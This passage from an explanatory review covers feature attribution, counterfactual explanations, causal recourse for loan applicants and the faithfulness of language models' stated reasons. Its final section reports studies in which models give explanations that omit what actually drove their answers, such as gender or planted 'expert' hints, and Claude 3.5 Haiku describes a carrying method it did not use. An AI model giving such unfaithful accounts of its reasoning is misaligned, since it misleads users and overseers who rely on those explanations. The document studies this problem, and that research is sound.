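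However, cc-Shapley still gives credit to the glucose reading, which is an effect of diabetes. Changing the reading would not give anybody the disease. So cc-Shapley removes one kind of spurious association without restricting credit to causes. A related method, do-Shapley, also intervenes on the feature under study, and it assigns zero credit to both breakfast and glucose. A doctor would prefer the cc-Shapley values for making a diagnosis but the do-Shapley values for finding a way to prevent diabetes.

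Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their method needs a known causal graph and assumes no hidden confounders. It also requires fitting two models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

### Learning the causes from data

Other researchers try to learn the causal relations instead of asking the user for them. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) study image classifiers, for which a single pixel is seldom a useful cause. They take features that people can recognise, such as the shape of a bird's wing, and add the classifier's output as another variable. They then use an algorithm called FCI to find patterns of independence among these variables and the causal graphs that could produce them, allowing for hidden common causes.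 The only causal knowledge they require is that the output cannot affect the content of the image.

The researchers tested FCI on 5,000 artificial images of bars, circles and rectangles. The label depended only on vertical bars and circles, but circles also made rectangles more likely. A network trained on the images reached 81% accuracy. The researchers then left circles out of the list of features. FCI correctly marked the vertical bar as a possible cause of the network's output. It linked the rectangle to the output only through an unrecorded common cause, which was the missing circle.

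The real images had no such answers to check against. For a bird classifier, the most stable possible causes were wing shape and wing pattern. For a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, they were collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lung and infiltration (a hazy area in the lung). SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model to the program's behaviour near one input) instead highlighted regions of the picture, and a highlighted wing does not show whether its shape or its pattern mattered.

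Sani and colleagues call their assessment subjective and say that medical experts should check it. The X-ray study used only 239 images. The method also assumes faithfulness, and it treats the network as if it computed approximately from the named features, although the network computes from pixels. Its arrows indicate causes of the network's output, as marginal Shapley values do, but don't show what causes pneumonia.

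Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, estimate effects on the outcome. For each feature, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they want

Δᵢ = E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)],

which they divide by the standard deviation of Y. This compares the average outcome when somebody sets the feature one standard deviation above its mean with the average when they set it one below.

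One method trains a neural network to estimate causal effects from a table of ordinary records alone. The training tables come from random structural causal models in 11 families, including linear systems, various non-linear ones and systems with hidden confounders. Because each model's equations are known, the true effects are known too. A user can then give the trained network a new table and get an estimated effect for every feature, without supplying a graph or naming a treatment.

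On new systems from the same families, the estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.95 for linear systems and 0.74 for linear systems with hidden confounders. Simple correlations between feature and outcome scored 0.62 and 0.60. In a separate comparison on linear systems with non-normal noise, FADO scored 0.98 and SHAP 0.51. SHAP was not designed for this task, so the gap mainly reflects the difference between predictive importance and causal effect. LiNGAM, an older method that assumes exactly this kind of system, scored 1.00. When the noise was normal, which obscures the direction of causation, FADO's score fell to 0.79.

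These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the collection of simulated systems supplies the causal assumptions as a prior, the statistical term for a starting assumption. Flaxman and colleagues prove that the ideal version of their network returns the average effect across the simulated systems that fit the table, weighted by how probable each system is. With enough data, this average converges on the true effect only if all the systems that fit equally well have the same effect.

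The two overdraft systems have identical records, but forcing accounts into overdraft rather than keeping them out raises missed payments by 60 percentage points in system A and has no effect in system B. If the training collection contained only these two systems, in equal numbers, an ideal FADO would output 30 points before scaling, which is wrong for both. This output would depend on the mixture of simulations and would not change with more records.

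A test on data from a real marketing trial exposed another weakness. A retailer had chosen at random who would receive an e-mail and recorded who then visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added decoy columns to the data, including a noisy copy of the outcome, which cannot cause the visit it copies. FADO gave this copy a large effect, +1.03, and the e-mail −0.01. SHAP also ranked the copy first. Across 124 other randomised trials, without decoys, FADO's estimates for the treatment correlated at 0.85 with the trials' own results. This test was easier because randomisation had already removed the confounding from the treatment column.

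Flaxman and colleagues also object that marginal Shapley values match the effects of interventions only if no feature causes another. This is true of interventions in the world, but Janzing and colleagues made their claim about entries on a form, where typing a new income into one field does not change the postcode in another.

### Limits even for the program

Attributions can also fail to describe the program itself. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) examines methods that are complete, meaning that the shares add up to the whole difference, and linear in the sense of the weighted-sum property above. SHAP is one such method. Another is Integrated Gradients, which adds up a program's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. The paper proves that such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring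 how a program behaves, provided the program comes from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

Even when a program has only one feature, the attribution alone may not show whether raising that feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose the feature takes the values 1 to 5 equally often. Program A returns 10, 20, 50, 60 and 60 for these values, and program B returns the same numbers in reverse. Both have an average output of 40, and both return 50 when the feature is 3. A complete attribution method divides the difference between the output and the average among the features, so it must give the only feature +10 in both programs. Yet raising the feature from 3 to 4 increases A's output to 60 and reduces B's to 20.

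The theorem proves only that these methods can fail this badly, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found results close to random guessing in experiments. The proof relies on programs that can bend in many places, whereas *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) concludes that no list of separate scores can represent even much simpler functions with only one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features together instead.

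A group of features may be the right unit for attribution. For example, a program might return 1 when exactly one of two boxes is ticked and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common and the output is 1, each box gets a Shapley value of 1/4. But changing either box alone would lower the output to 0, not to the 3/4 left after subtracting that box's Shapley value.

Feature rankings are also unreliable when two features carry nearly the same information. A trained model may rely on either one, so the two features can appear in opposite orders in the rankings for two equally accurate models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once, and that the order of such a pair is effectively a coin toss. They recommend averaging SHAP values over many trained models. This makes the ranking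 more stable, but the bank scored the applicant with only one of those models, and the average may not describe it.

Some inferences from attributions remain safe. If a program adds up its features with fixed weights, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, so anyone who knows that distance can work out the weight. For very small changes to an input, the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each feature) predicts what a smooth program will do. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then querying the program repeatedly.

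## Do counterfactual explanations tell people what would change a decision?

A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. It can tell a refused applicant what would have got her the loan, which she can't learn just from being told how many points each entry added to her score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving one with every automated decision. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan if her income had been £45,000. They want such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time.

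### The nearest input with a different output

Many changes to a form would turn a refusal into an approval, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. Training adjusts the weights, whereas they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. With x for the actual input, f for the program and y′ for the desired output, they solve

arg min_x′ max_λ λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises a candidate input x′ whose output misses the target y′, and d is the distance between x′ and the actual input. Wachter and colleagues minimise the sum, increase λ to penalise misses more heavily, and repeat until the output is close enough to y′. Different starting points can lead to different counterfactuals, and they suggest giving people several.

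The distance they recommend is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a person's value for feature k and the median value. Dividing by it puts pounds of income and years at an address on a comparable scale. Adding up plain differences instead of their squares favours answers that change only a few entries.

The choice of distance can greatly affect the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With unscaled squared distances, the results included grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, because grade averages vary over a narrow range and even absurd changes to them counted as small. The recommended distance left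 the grade averages alone and changed the exam scores, and for both black students it also changed race to white.

### What the statement establishes

A counterfactual explanation is a causal claim about the program, not about borrowers or students. If the search found the nearest input, every entry it changed passes a version of Woodward's test. If the network had ignored race, changing a student's race back would have left the output the same and brought the input closer to the original, so the nearest input would not have differed in race. The explanations for the two black students therefore show that the network used race.

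An explanation that leaves race unchanged does not show that the model ignores race, as Wachter and colleagues warn. The explanations for the three white students left race unchanged, although explanations of the same network's predictions for other students changed it.

If explaining an output means giving people true beliefs about its causes, a list of the nearest changes may be inadequate because it can leave out the most important cause. Suppose a program would have approved a black applicant if her form had said "white" or if her income had been £2,000 higher. If the change in income counts as smaller, the bank will mention only her income. A dishonest bank could choose a distance measure that always counts a change of race as larger. The applicant would get a true explanation but wouldn't learn her best ground for contesting the refusal.

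Giving several different explanations makes such an omission less likely but does not rule it out. Ruling it out would require testing every combination of entries, and a form with 30 entries has more than a billion combinations. It is more practical for an auditor who suspects one feature to search directly for changes that involve it.

The nearest input that would change the decision may also be one that could never occur. For an image classifier, it is often the same picture with changes too faint to see, which researchers call adversarial perturbations. The counterfactual is still true of the program, but it explains almost nothing to a person. Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals cannot reliably explain decisions about images until researchers can better describe which images are realistic.

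### From explanation to advice

Algorithmic recourse is the process of getting an unfavourable automated decision reversed. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue that counterfactual explanations are a poor guide to it, because they describe an application form with different entries but don't show what would happen if the applicant acted.

In their example, a program approves a loan if income plus five times savings comes to at least $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, which comes to $200,000. A counterfactual explanation could tell her that the program would have approved her with an income of $100,000, or with savings of $30,000. Both statements are true. But in this example people save 30% of their salary, so

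savings = 0.3 × income + U,

where U stands for everything else that affects her savings. To find out what a raise of $10,000 would do, we compute a counterfactual in three steps.

1. Infer the unobserved factors (abduction). Her salary accounts for 0.3 × $75,000 = $22,500 of her savings, so U is $2,500.
2. Intervene (action). Set her income to $85,000 and leave the equation for savings in place.
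3. Recompute (prediction). Her savings become 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000. The total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, and the program approves.

A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, although the explanation specified $25,000. The explanation held her savings at $25,000, so following it as advice would mean earning a third more and saving none of the increase. Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to produce the input it describes only if the changed features do not affect any others. Their equation does not account for the year she would need to save the extra $3,000.

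Ignoring these effects can also lead us to advise too small a change. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) consider a lender that requires income to exceed spending by a fixed amount. If we express their example in pounds, the applicant earns £10,000, spends £5,000 and needs a gap of £10,000. If her spending stays fixed, she needs £5,000 more income. If she spends 60p of every extra pound, she needs £12,500 more, and if she spends all of it, no raise will help.

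Instead of the nearest input that changes the output, Karimi and colleagues look for the set of interventions that changes it with the least effort. They tested this on German credit records. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual was to be six years older. The least-effort intervention was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which also shortened his repayment period. For 50 people with unfavourable outputs, following counterfactual explanations took on average 39% more effort with one kind of predictive model and 65% more with another. The paper proves that the least-effort intervention can never take more effort than the counterfactual advice, so the direction of this result was guaranteed. The size of the difference depends on how they measured effort, and the estimates assume that the causal equations they fitted by linear regression are right.

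### Approval without repayment

The causal model in the savings example describes how features affect one another, but it does not include repayment. Suppose again that insecure work causes defaults, and that frequent moves accompany insecure work but do not cause defaults themselves. If the program gives higher risk scores to people who have moved recently, an applicant can lower her score and get the loan by staying at one address for two years, but her work is as insecure as before, so she is no more likely to repay.

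König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a change in the output "acceptance" and a change in the outcome "improvement". Changing the output without improving the outcome is "gaming", which *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines in the same causal way. In one of König and colleagues' simulations, an employer's program predicts programming skill from causes of skill, such as a degree, and from signs of it, such as the number of code changes a person has made on the website GitHub. The advice from both counterfactual explanations and Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse was only to polish a GitHub profile, and almost nobody who followed it became more skilled.

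König and colleagues propose instead to recommend the easiest action that makes a good outcome probable enough. Such an action must change a cause of the outcome, so applicants are told to get a degree or gain experience. If the action gives a good outcome with probability γ, and the program accepts people whose predicted probability is above t, the chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, that is 0.9. This bound holds only if the program is accurate, the causal graph is correct and there are no hidden confounders. Under those conditions, acting on causes, unlike padding a profile, preserves the relation between the features and the outcome found in the records, so the program's predictions stay accurate.

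Applicants who improve are also more likely to stay accepted when a model is refitted. König and colleagues fitted new models of similar accuracy to the same data. These models were unlikely to accept people who had followed the other methods' advice, but they accepted nearly as many of those who had improved as the original model had. This matters because lenders often refit their models before an applicant can reapply.

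The drawback is that a degree takes far longer than a few additions to GitHub, and an applicant who needs money now may reasonably prefer the quicker route. König and colleagues reply that a lender who promises to approve applicants who take that route commits itself to misclassifying people, and that without a promise the applicant may waste her effort. This is a good argument about what lenders should recommend, but it doesn't cover someone refused because of her country of origin. She has nothing to improve and needs to know what the program used so that she can contest the decision. König and colleagues recommend giving such people counterfactual explanations as well.

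### When two causes each suffice

Suppose a program refuses anyone whose income is below £30,000 or whose credit history is shorter than three years. An applicant earns £25,000 and has a one-year history. The program would still refuse her if she fixed only one of these problems. Under the "but for" test, a factor causes a decision only if the decision would have been different without it, so neither her income nor her history caused the refusal. A bank that checked one entry at a time could therefore deny that either mattered. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

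Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event, is designed to deal with them. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, one or more facts are an actual cause of an event if they meet three conditions:

1. The facts and the event both occurred.
2. The event would not have occurred if those facts had been different, perhaps while we hold some other variables at the values they actually had.
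3. No smaller selection of those facts meets the second condition.

Low income alone fails the second condition, because the program still refuses her if we raise her income and leave her history at one year. Her short history alone fails for the same reason. The two facts together pass, because changing both leads to approval and changing only one does not, so together they are the actual cause and each is part of it. Earlier versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition also allowed other variables to take values they did not have, within limits. Under those versions, low income is a cause by itself, because her income would have determined the decision if her history had been long enough. Whichever version we use, an honest explanation has to mention both grounds.

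Holding variables at their actual values matters more when one ground for refusal pre-empts the other. Suppose the program checks income first, refuses the applicant if it is too low, and otherwise checks her credit history. Income still fails the "but for" test, because with a higher income she would have reached the history check and failed it. In fact the history check never ran, so it did not refuse her. If we hold fixed that it did not refuse her and raise her income, the program approves her, so her low income is an actual cause. Her credit history is not a cause, because the income check refuses her whatever her history is.

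This program and the earlier one return the same output for every possible form, so nobody can tell them apart by changing entries and observing outputs. Yet the actual cause of the refusal differs, and identifying it requires knowing the steps each program takes between form and output. Components inside a neural network can also back one another up in this way, which complicates the experiments described in later sections.

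Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, bases a definition of actual causation entirely on explanations that guide action, because people increasingly use predictive models to predict the results of actions, although the models are built to predict observations. He defines both sufficient and counterfactual explanations, and argues that different explanations guide action in different circumstances. The applicant with two failings shows why this is plausible. Knowing that a higher income and a longer history would have changed the output helps her only if nothing else on her form changes before she reapplies. If other entries may change, she needs to know which conditions are enough for approval regardless of those entries.

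One objection is that people also want explanations of things they cannot act on. An applicant cannot change her race, but she may badly need to know that it affected her score. A defender of Beckers could answer that making a complaint is also an action. That seems right, but to complain she needs to know how the program treated her, not what would happen if she changed.

### Advice from an uncertain causal model

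The advice to seek a $10,000 raise depended on knowing the equation for savings. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) study what to recommend when several causal graphs fit the same records. In their mortgage example, the data cannot show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt is slightly harder but works under either graph.

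Li and colleagues' stricter method recommends an action only if it works under every candidate graph. This can leave people with no advice, for example when the one feature they can change might be an effect of the feature the program uses rather than a cause of it. Their looser method requires the action to work under only a chosen share of the graphs. In a simulation with 20 variables and 1,000 people, loosening the requirement raised the number who received advice from 341 to 436, but the number whose advice worked fell from 251 to 184. The success rate therefore fell from about 74% to 42%. Even the strict advice failed about a quarter of the time, perhaps partly because the equations for each graph were also estimates. Both methods also require the set of candidate graphs to be supplied.

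Even someone who knows the correct causal graph may be unable to tell what will happen to a particular person, for the same reason that a drug trial cannot show who would have survived without the drug. Plečko and colleagues construct two systems that produce identical records and experimental results, but an action changes a score of w to 1 + w in one and to 1 − w in the other. If an applicant scores 0.5 and needs 1, following the same advice would get her approved in the first system but leave her score unchanged in the second.

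Plečko and colleagues also question whether recourse is a counterfactual. The three-step computation keeps the unobserved factors as they were, but they may have changed by the time someone reapplies. Suppose the applicant with the $10,000 raise has a car repair that reduces U from $2,500 to $1,500 before she reapplies. Her savings will be $27,000 and her total will be $220,000, so the program will refuse her again. Their own example is a student who fails an exam, attends the teaching assistants' office hours and tries again two weeks later. Her ability is probably much the same, but her sleep and stress may have changed.

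Their method therefore allows the unobserved factors to change between attempts while remaining related. With only ordinary records, it has to assume how closely the two attempts are related, using a standard statistical formula called Frank's copula. It also assumes that, among people with the same values of the relevant causes, the factors follow the same distribution before and after the action. A lender with records of the same people before and after they acted can test whether the formula fits. If it doesn't, the lender can use those records to estimate the effects without the formula.

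Advice can also change the population that a program scores. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models how recommended actions affect both the features and the outcome. Because both can change, a program fitted to the old records may no longer work well for people who followed its advice. The paper gives conditions under which a lender can efficiently find a program that still works well after people respond to it. It assumes that the lender knows the structural causal model, and leaves uncertainty about the causal graph to future work.

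## Are a language model's stated reasons the causes of its answer?

A bank that scores applications with a language model could ask the model for its reasons. The reply would be in fluent, ordinary language, which is easier to follow than a list of attributions. But the model computes this reply in a further step, which might not use whatever determined the answer.

A language model writes text piece by piece, computing each piece from all the text so far. Suppose it labels an application "high risk" and a loan officer then asks why. The model computes its reply from the application, the label and the officer's question. It can reuse activations from when it first processed the application, but it could also give reasons that usually accompany the label "high risk". In that case, the reply would be the same if the officer had typed the label herself. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026)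 point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that developers optimise language models to write coherent and helpful text, which makes the models' explanations plausible whether or not they are faithful.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can be a cause of the answer, because the model computes the answer partly from it. But the model might have given the same answer whatever it had written, in which case the text was not a cause. Even when the text does determine the answer, it can leave out what led the model to write it. For example, a bias against an applicant may lead the model to write only about her weaknesses, and that text may then determine the answer without mentioning the bias.

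### Changing the prompt

To test whether a stated reason is faithful, researchers change one factor in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that factor. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. One was a highly intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. The model preferred the woman in 74 of 100 trials.

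The researchers then swapped only the applicants' genders. If gender had no influence, the model would still have preferred the 26-year-old about 74% of the time. Instead, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials. None of its explanations mentioned gender. One explanation for choosing the younger applicant cited problem-solving skills, and one for choosing the older applicant cited her life and work experience.

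Miles Turpin and colleagues published one of the first studies of this kind in 2023. They gave models worked examples that pushed them towards a particular answer. The models' answers shifted that way, but their written reasoning contained other reasons and no mention of the examples. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used hints in a similar way to test reasoning models, which write at length before they answer.

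Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested the explanations that models give after answering. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Models chose that option about 22% of the time even without the sentence, so Eftekharizadeh asked every question both ways and counted only the increase. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested attributed their answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

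The three models with these large increases are small, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests become less useful as models improve, because better models follow misleading cues less often and so there is less influence to report. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, which says the company had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

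Newer models can still fail the reverse test, in which the facts stay the same and researchers check whether the model's report changes. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 a task in which a system rejected every submission. The models had to rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at each step. One of their tools was described as clearing "internal buffers" and restoring equilibrium, but it did nothing. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although the task was still impossible. This result concerns reports of strain, not reasons for an answer. Szeider also allows that the tool's description may have changed some internal state that the ratings reflected correctly.

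Herrewijnen and colleagues object to tests that alter the prompt, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, a missing comma can change its answer, and an edited prompt may be unnatural enough to cause odd behaviour. By Woodward's test, a comma that changes the answer is a cause of it, even if it would look strange in an explanation. But a researcher who changes both a gender and a comma in a prompt cannot tell which had the effect. These objections are good reasons to repeat each question many times and to compare the edit with an irrelevant one, but they do not rule out testing with altered prompts.

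### Measuring each influence

Matton and colleagues extended the nursing example into a general method. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept C on the answer Y to a question x is the average, over the alternative versions c′, of

D( P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x) ).

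D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are the same. For the gender swap in the nursing example, D is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.26) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.74) ≈ 0.42. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across all the concepts in the question, between a concept's effect and the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence.

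They applied the method to questions that Turpin and colleagues had designed to elicit biased choices from models. In one, a rich man and a low-income man have signed up to help with a library's bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The question is which man is generally incompetent, and the model can also answer "undetermined".

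| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: explanations citing it | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Which man was rich | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

Both models almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but both models often chose the man who was asking for help. So ambiguity alone did not explain why they had answered "undetermined" before. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models decline to choose when a question mentions social identity, and that the explanations hide this. GPT-3.5 was also more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was the rich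 one, and its explanations did not mention that either.

For this question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 and GPT-4o scored −0.34. GPT-3.5's score is high even though its explanations almost never mentioned the second-largest influence. Explanations can therefore have a high correlation score and still omit something that matters to the people concerned.

Over 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, their scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The ranking of the models is uncertain because the margins of error are large (the 0.75 could be anything from 0.42 to 1.00). One medical question describes a 19-year-old who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses treatment. Her mental status on arrival at the hospital affected Claude's answer more than any other concept, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations.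 It almost always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter as much effect.

The method changes one concept at a time, so it can miss causes that would each be enough alone to produce the answer, like the loan applicant's two failings. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes mishandles correlated concepts and suggest changing several at once. The method also depends on the second language model to rewrite the questions, and that model occasionally makes mistakes.

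### Changing the written reasoning

Changing the prompt shows what influenced the answer, but not whether the written reasoning did. To test that, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning. One question was what share of an imaginary country's population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model calculated 24% of 30%, got 7.2%, and chose that option. The researchers then changed the 24% in the model's reasoning to 20% and let it continue. It got 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still gave the figure as 24%, so the written reasoning did influence the answer.

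They also cut the reasoning short after each sentence to see what the model would answer at that point. On a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, and the model answered these about as well without any written reasoning.

Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of eight tasks, it changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of a model with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a more capable model can often reach the answer without writing anything down. If so, the same model could depend on its written reasoning for hard problems but not for easy ones, and their experiments with addition fit this pattern.

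Written reasoning might also improve answers for reasons unrelated to what it says. It gives the network more computation before it answers, and its wording could carry information that human readers miss. In the model tested, replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing it made almost no difference, which is evidence against both possibilities.

These results don't settle whether the reasoning is faithful. A model may give the same answer without its written reasoning because it has already computed the same steps internally. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to check what the network computed, and they present their tests as ruling out particular failures rather than proving faithfulness.

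### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues measured how much an explanation tells its reader about the model's behaviour. In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess what the first model will decide about another patient whose record differs in at most two features. The predictor makes one guess with the explanation and one without it. If A is the share of correct guesses, the measure is

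(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without).

For example, suppose a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them. With explanations, it makes 14 errors in every 100 guesses instead of 20, a net reduction of 30%. The reduction is net because an explanation can also turn a correct guess into a wrong one.

The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The models' explanations removed between 11.0% and 36.5% of prediction errors, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models' answers are partly random. For Qwen3-32B, explanations removed 36% of the errors, while a perfect predictor could have removed only about 78%.

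Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

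Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task. When the task was to predict a person's income, explanations were more likely to mislead the predictors if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. This pattern is evidence against the idea that models mainly hide bias.

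An explanation could improve predictions just by giving a sensible argument for the answer, even if it contained nothing specific to the model that wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The original explanations removed between 30% and 36% of prediction errors, and the share fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points with the replacements. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could supply. The small remainder still counts against the claim by Herrewijnen and colleagues that language models have no access to the processes behind their outputs.

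Models can also explain an answer by naming a change that would reverse it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to classify texts such as film reviews, then edit each text slightly so that their own answer would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the correlation between size and success was 0.87.

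An edit that flips the answer is a true counterfactual explanation of that answer. But changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would flip almost any competent model's verdict on a film review, so larger models may just be better at the task, not at explaining themselves. Comparing each model's edits with those of another model, as Mayne and colleagues did with explanations, would help to separate these two abilities. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before making their edits. The edits then more closely matched the passages that human readers had marked as important, but they flipped the answer less often and so were less faithful.

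Some stated reasons can be tested by changing the input. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked models to choose between candidates described in short profiles and to say what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. About a third of the specific complaints were false: the profile did contain the information. Rastogi tested the others by adding the missing fact. In one example, a model had to say which of two films had a director who died later. It rejected one candidate, saying that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that candidate. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length had no effect.

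In one run, with three models and 387 questions, there were about 3.6 questions on which only the missing fact drew the model to the rejected candidate for every one on which only the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). Neither a second run with different models nor a third with six candidates instead of four confirmed the result.

Rastogi designed the study around a different comparison. If a model's choice depends on whether a fact is present, adding the fact to a third candidate that also lacks it should draw the model's choice toward that candidate too. In the first run, this effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.24). It was significant in the run with six candidates, but only because of one model. In that run, an irrelevant sentence also drew the models' choices more when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate than to the third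 one (p = 0.0008). Part of the effect of adding the fact a model called missing may therefore depend on which profile changed and not on what the new sentence says.

### Training models to report influences

Nobody has a collection of faithful explanations to train models on, because a factor that influences one model's answer may not influence another's. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, therefore test each model as they train it. In their example, the model is asked why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers insert the word "secretly", which might change the answer to wanting to take credit. They reward the model for mentioning the inserted word if that word changed its answer, and for leaving it out otherwise.

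Researchers trained two models with 8 billion weights each to report what influenced their answers. The correlation between influencing the answer and appearing in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and it reached 0.691 on a kind of question not included in training. But models that had learned to report inserted words did not reliably report the influence of a user's stated opinion, or vice versa. A developer who trains a model to disclose one kind of influence therefore can't assume that it will disclose others, which the developer may not know about.

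Cheah and colleagues also trained models to predict whether an insertion would change their answer. The predictions became much more accurate, but the models' explanations of their answers still left out those influences. A model may therefore be able to identify an influence that its explanation omits.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) hid each word of a text in turn to find the one that most influenced a model's answer, then trained the model to name that word. On one set of short texts, removing the word named by the larger of their two models changed its answer 25.5% of the time after training, up from 14% before. Removing even the words chosen for the training examples changed the answer only about 30% of the time, perhaps because an answer often doesn't depend on any single word. Models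 trained on one style of explanation, such as naming the word, also improved at others, such as replacing it to reverse the answer.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

All of these tests compare an explanation with the model's answers, but two different processes can give the same answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the computation inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Using methods described in a later section, they worked out which activations influenced which others and found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits and what amounts to a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

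When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it gave the method taught in schools as its explanation, stating that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. These steps justify the answer 95, but the traced computation did not carry a 1. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, whereas its own way of adding developed because it helped to predict the right digits.

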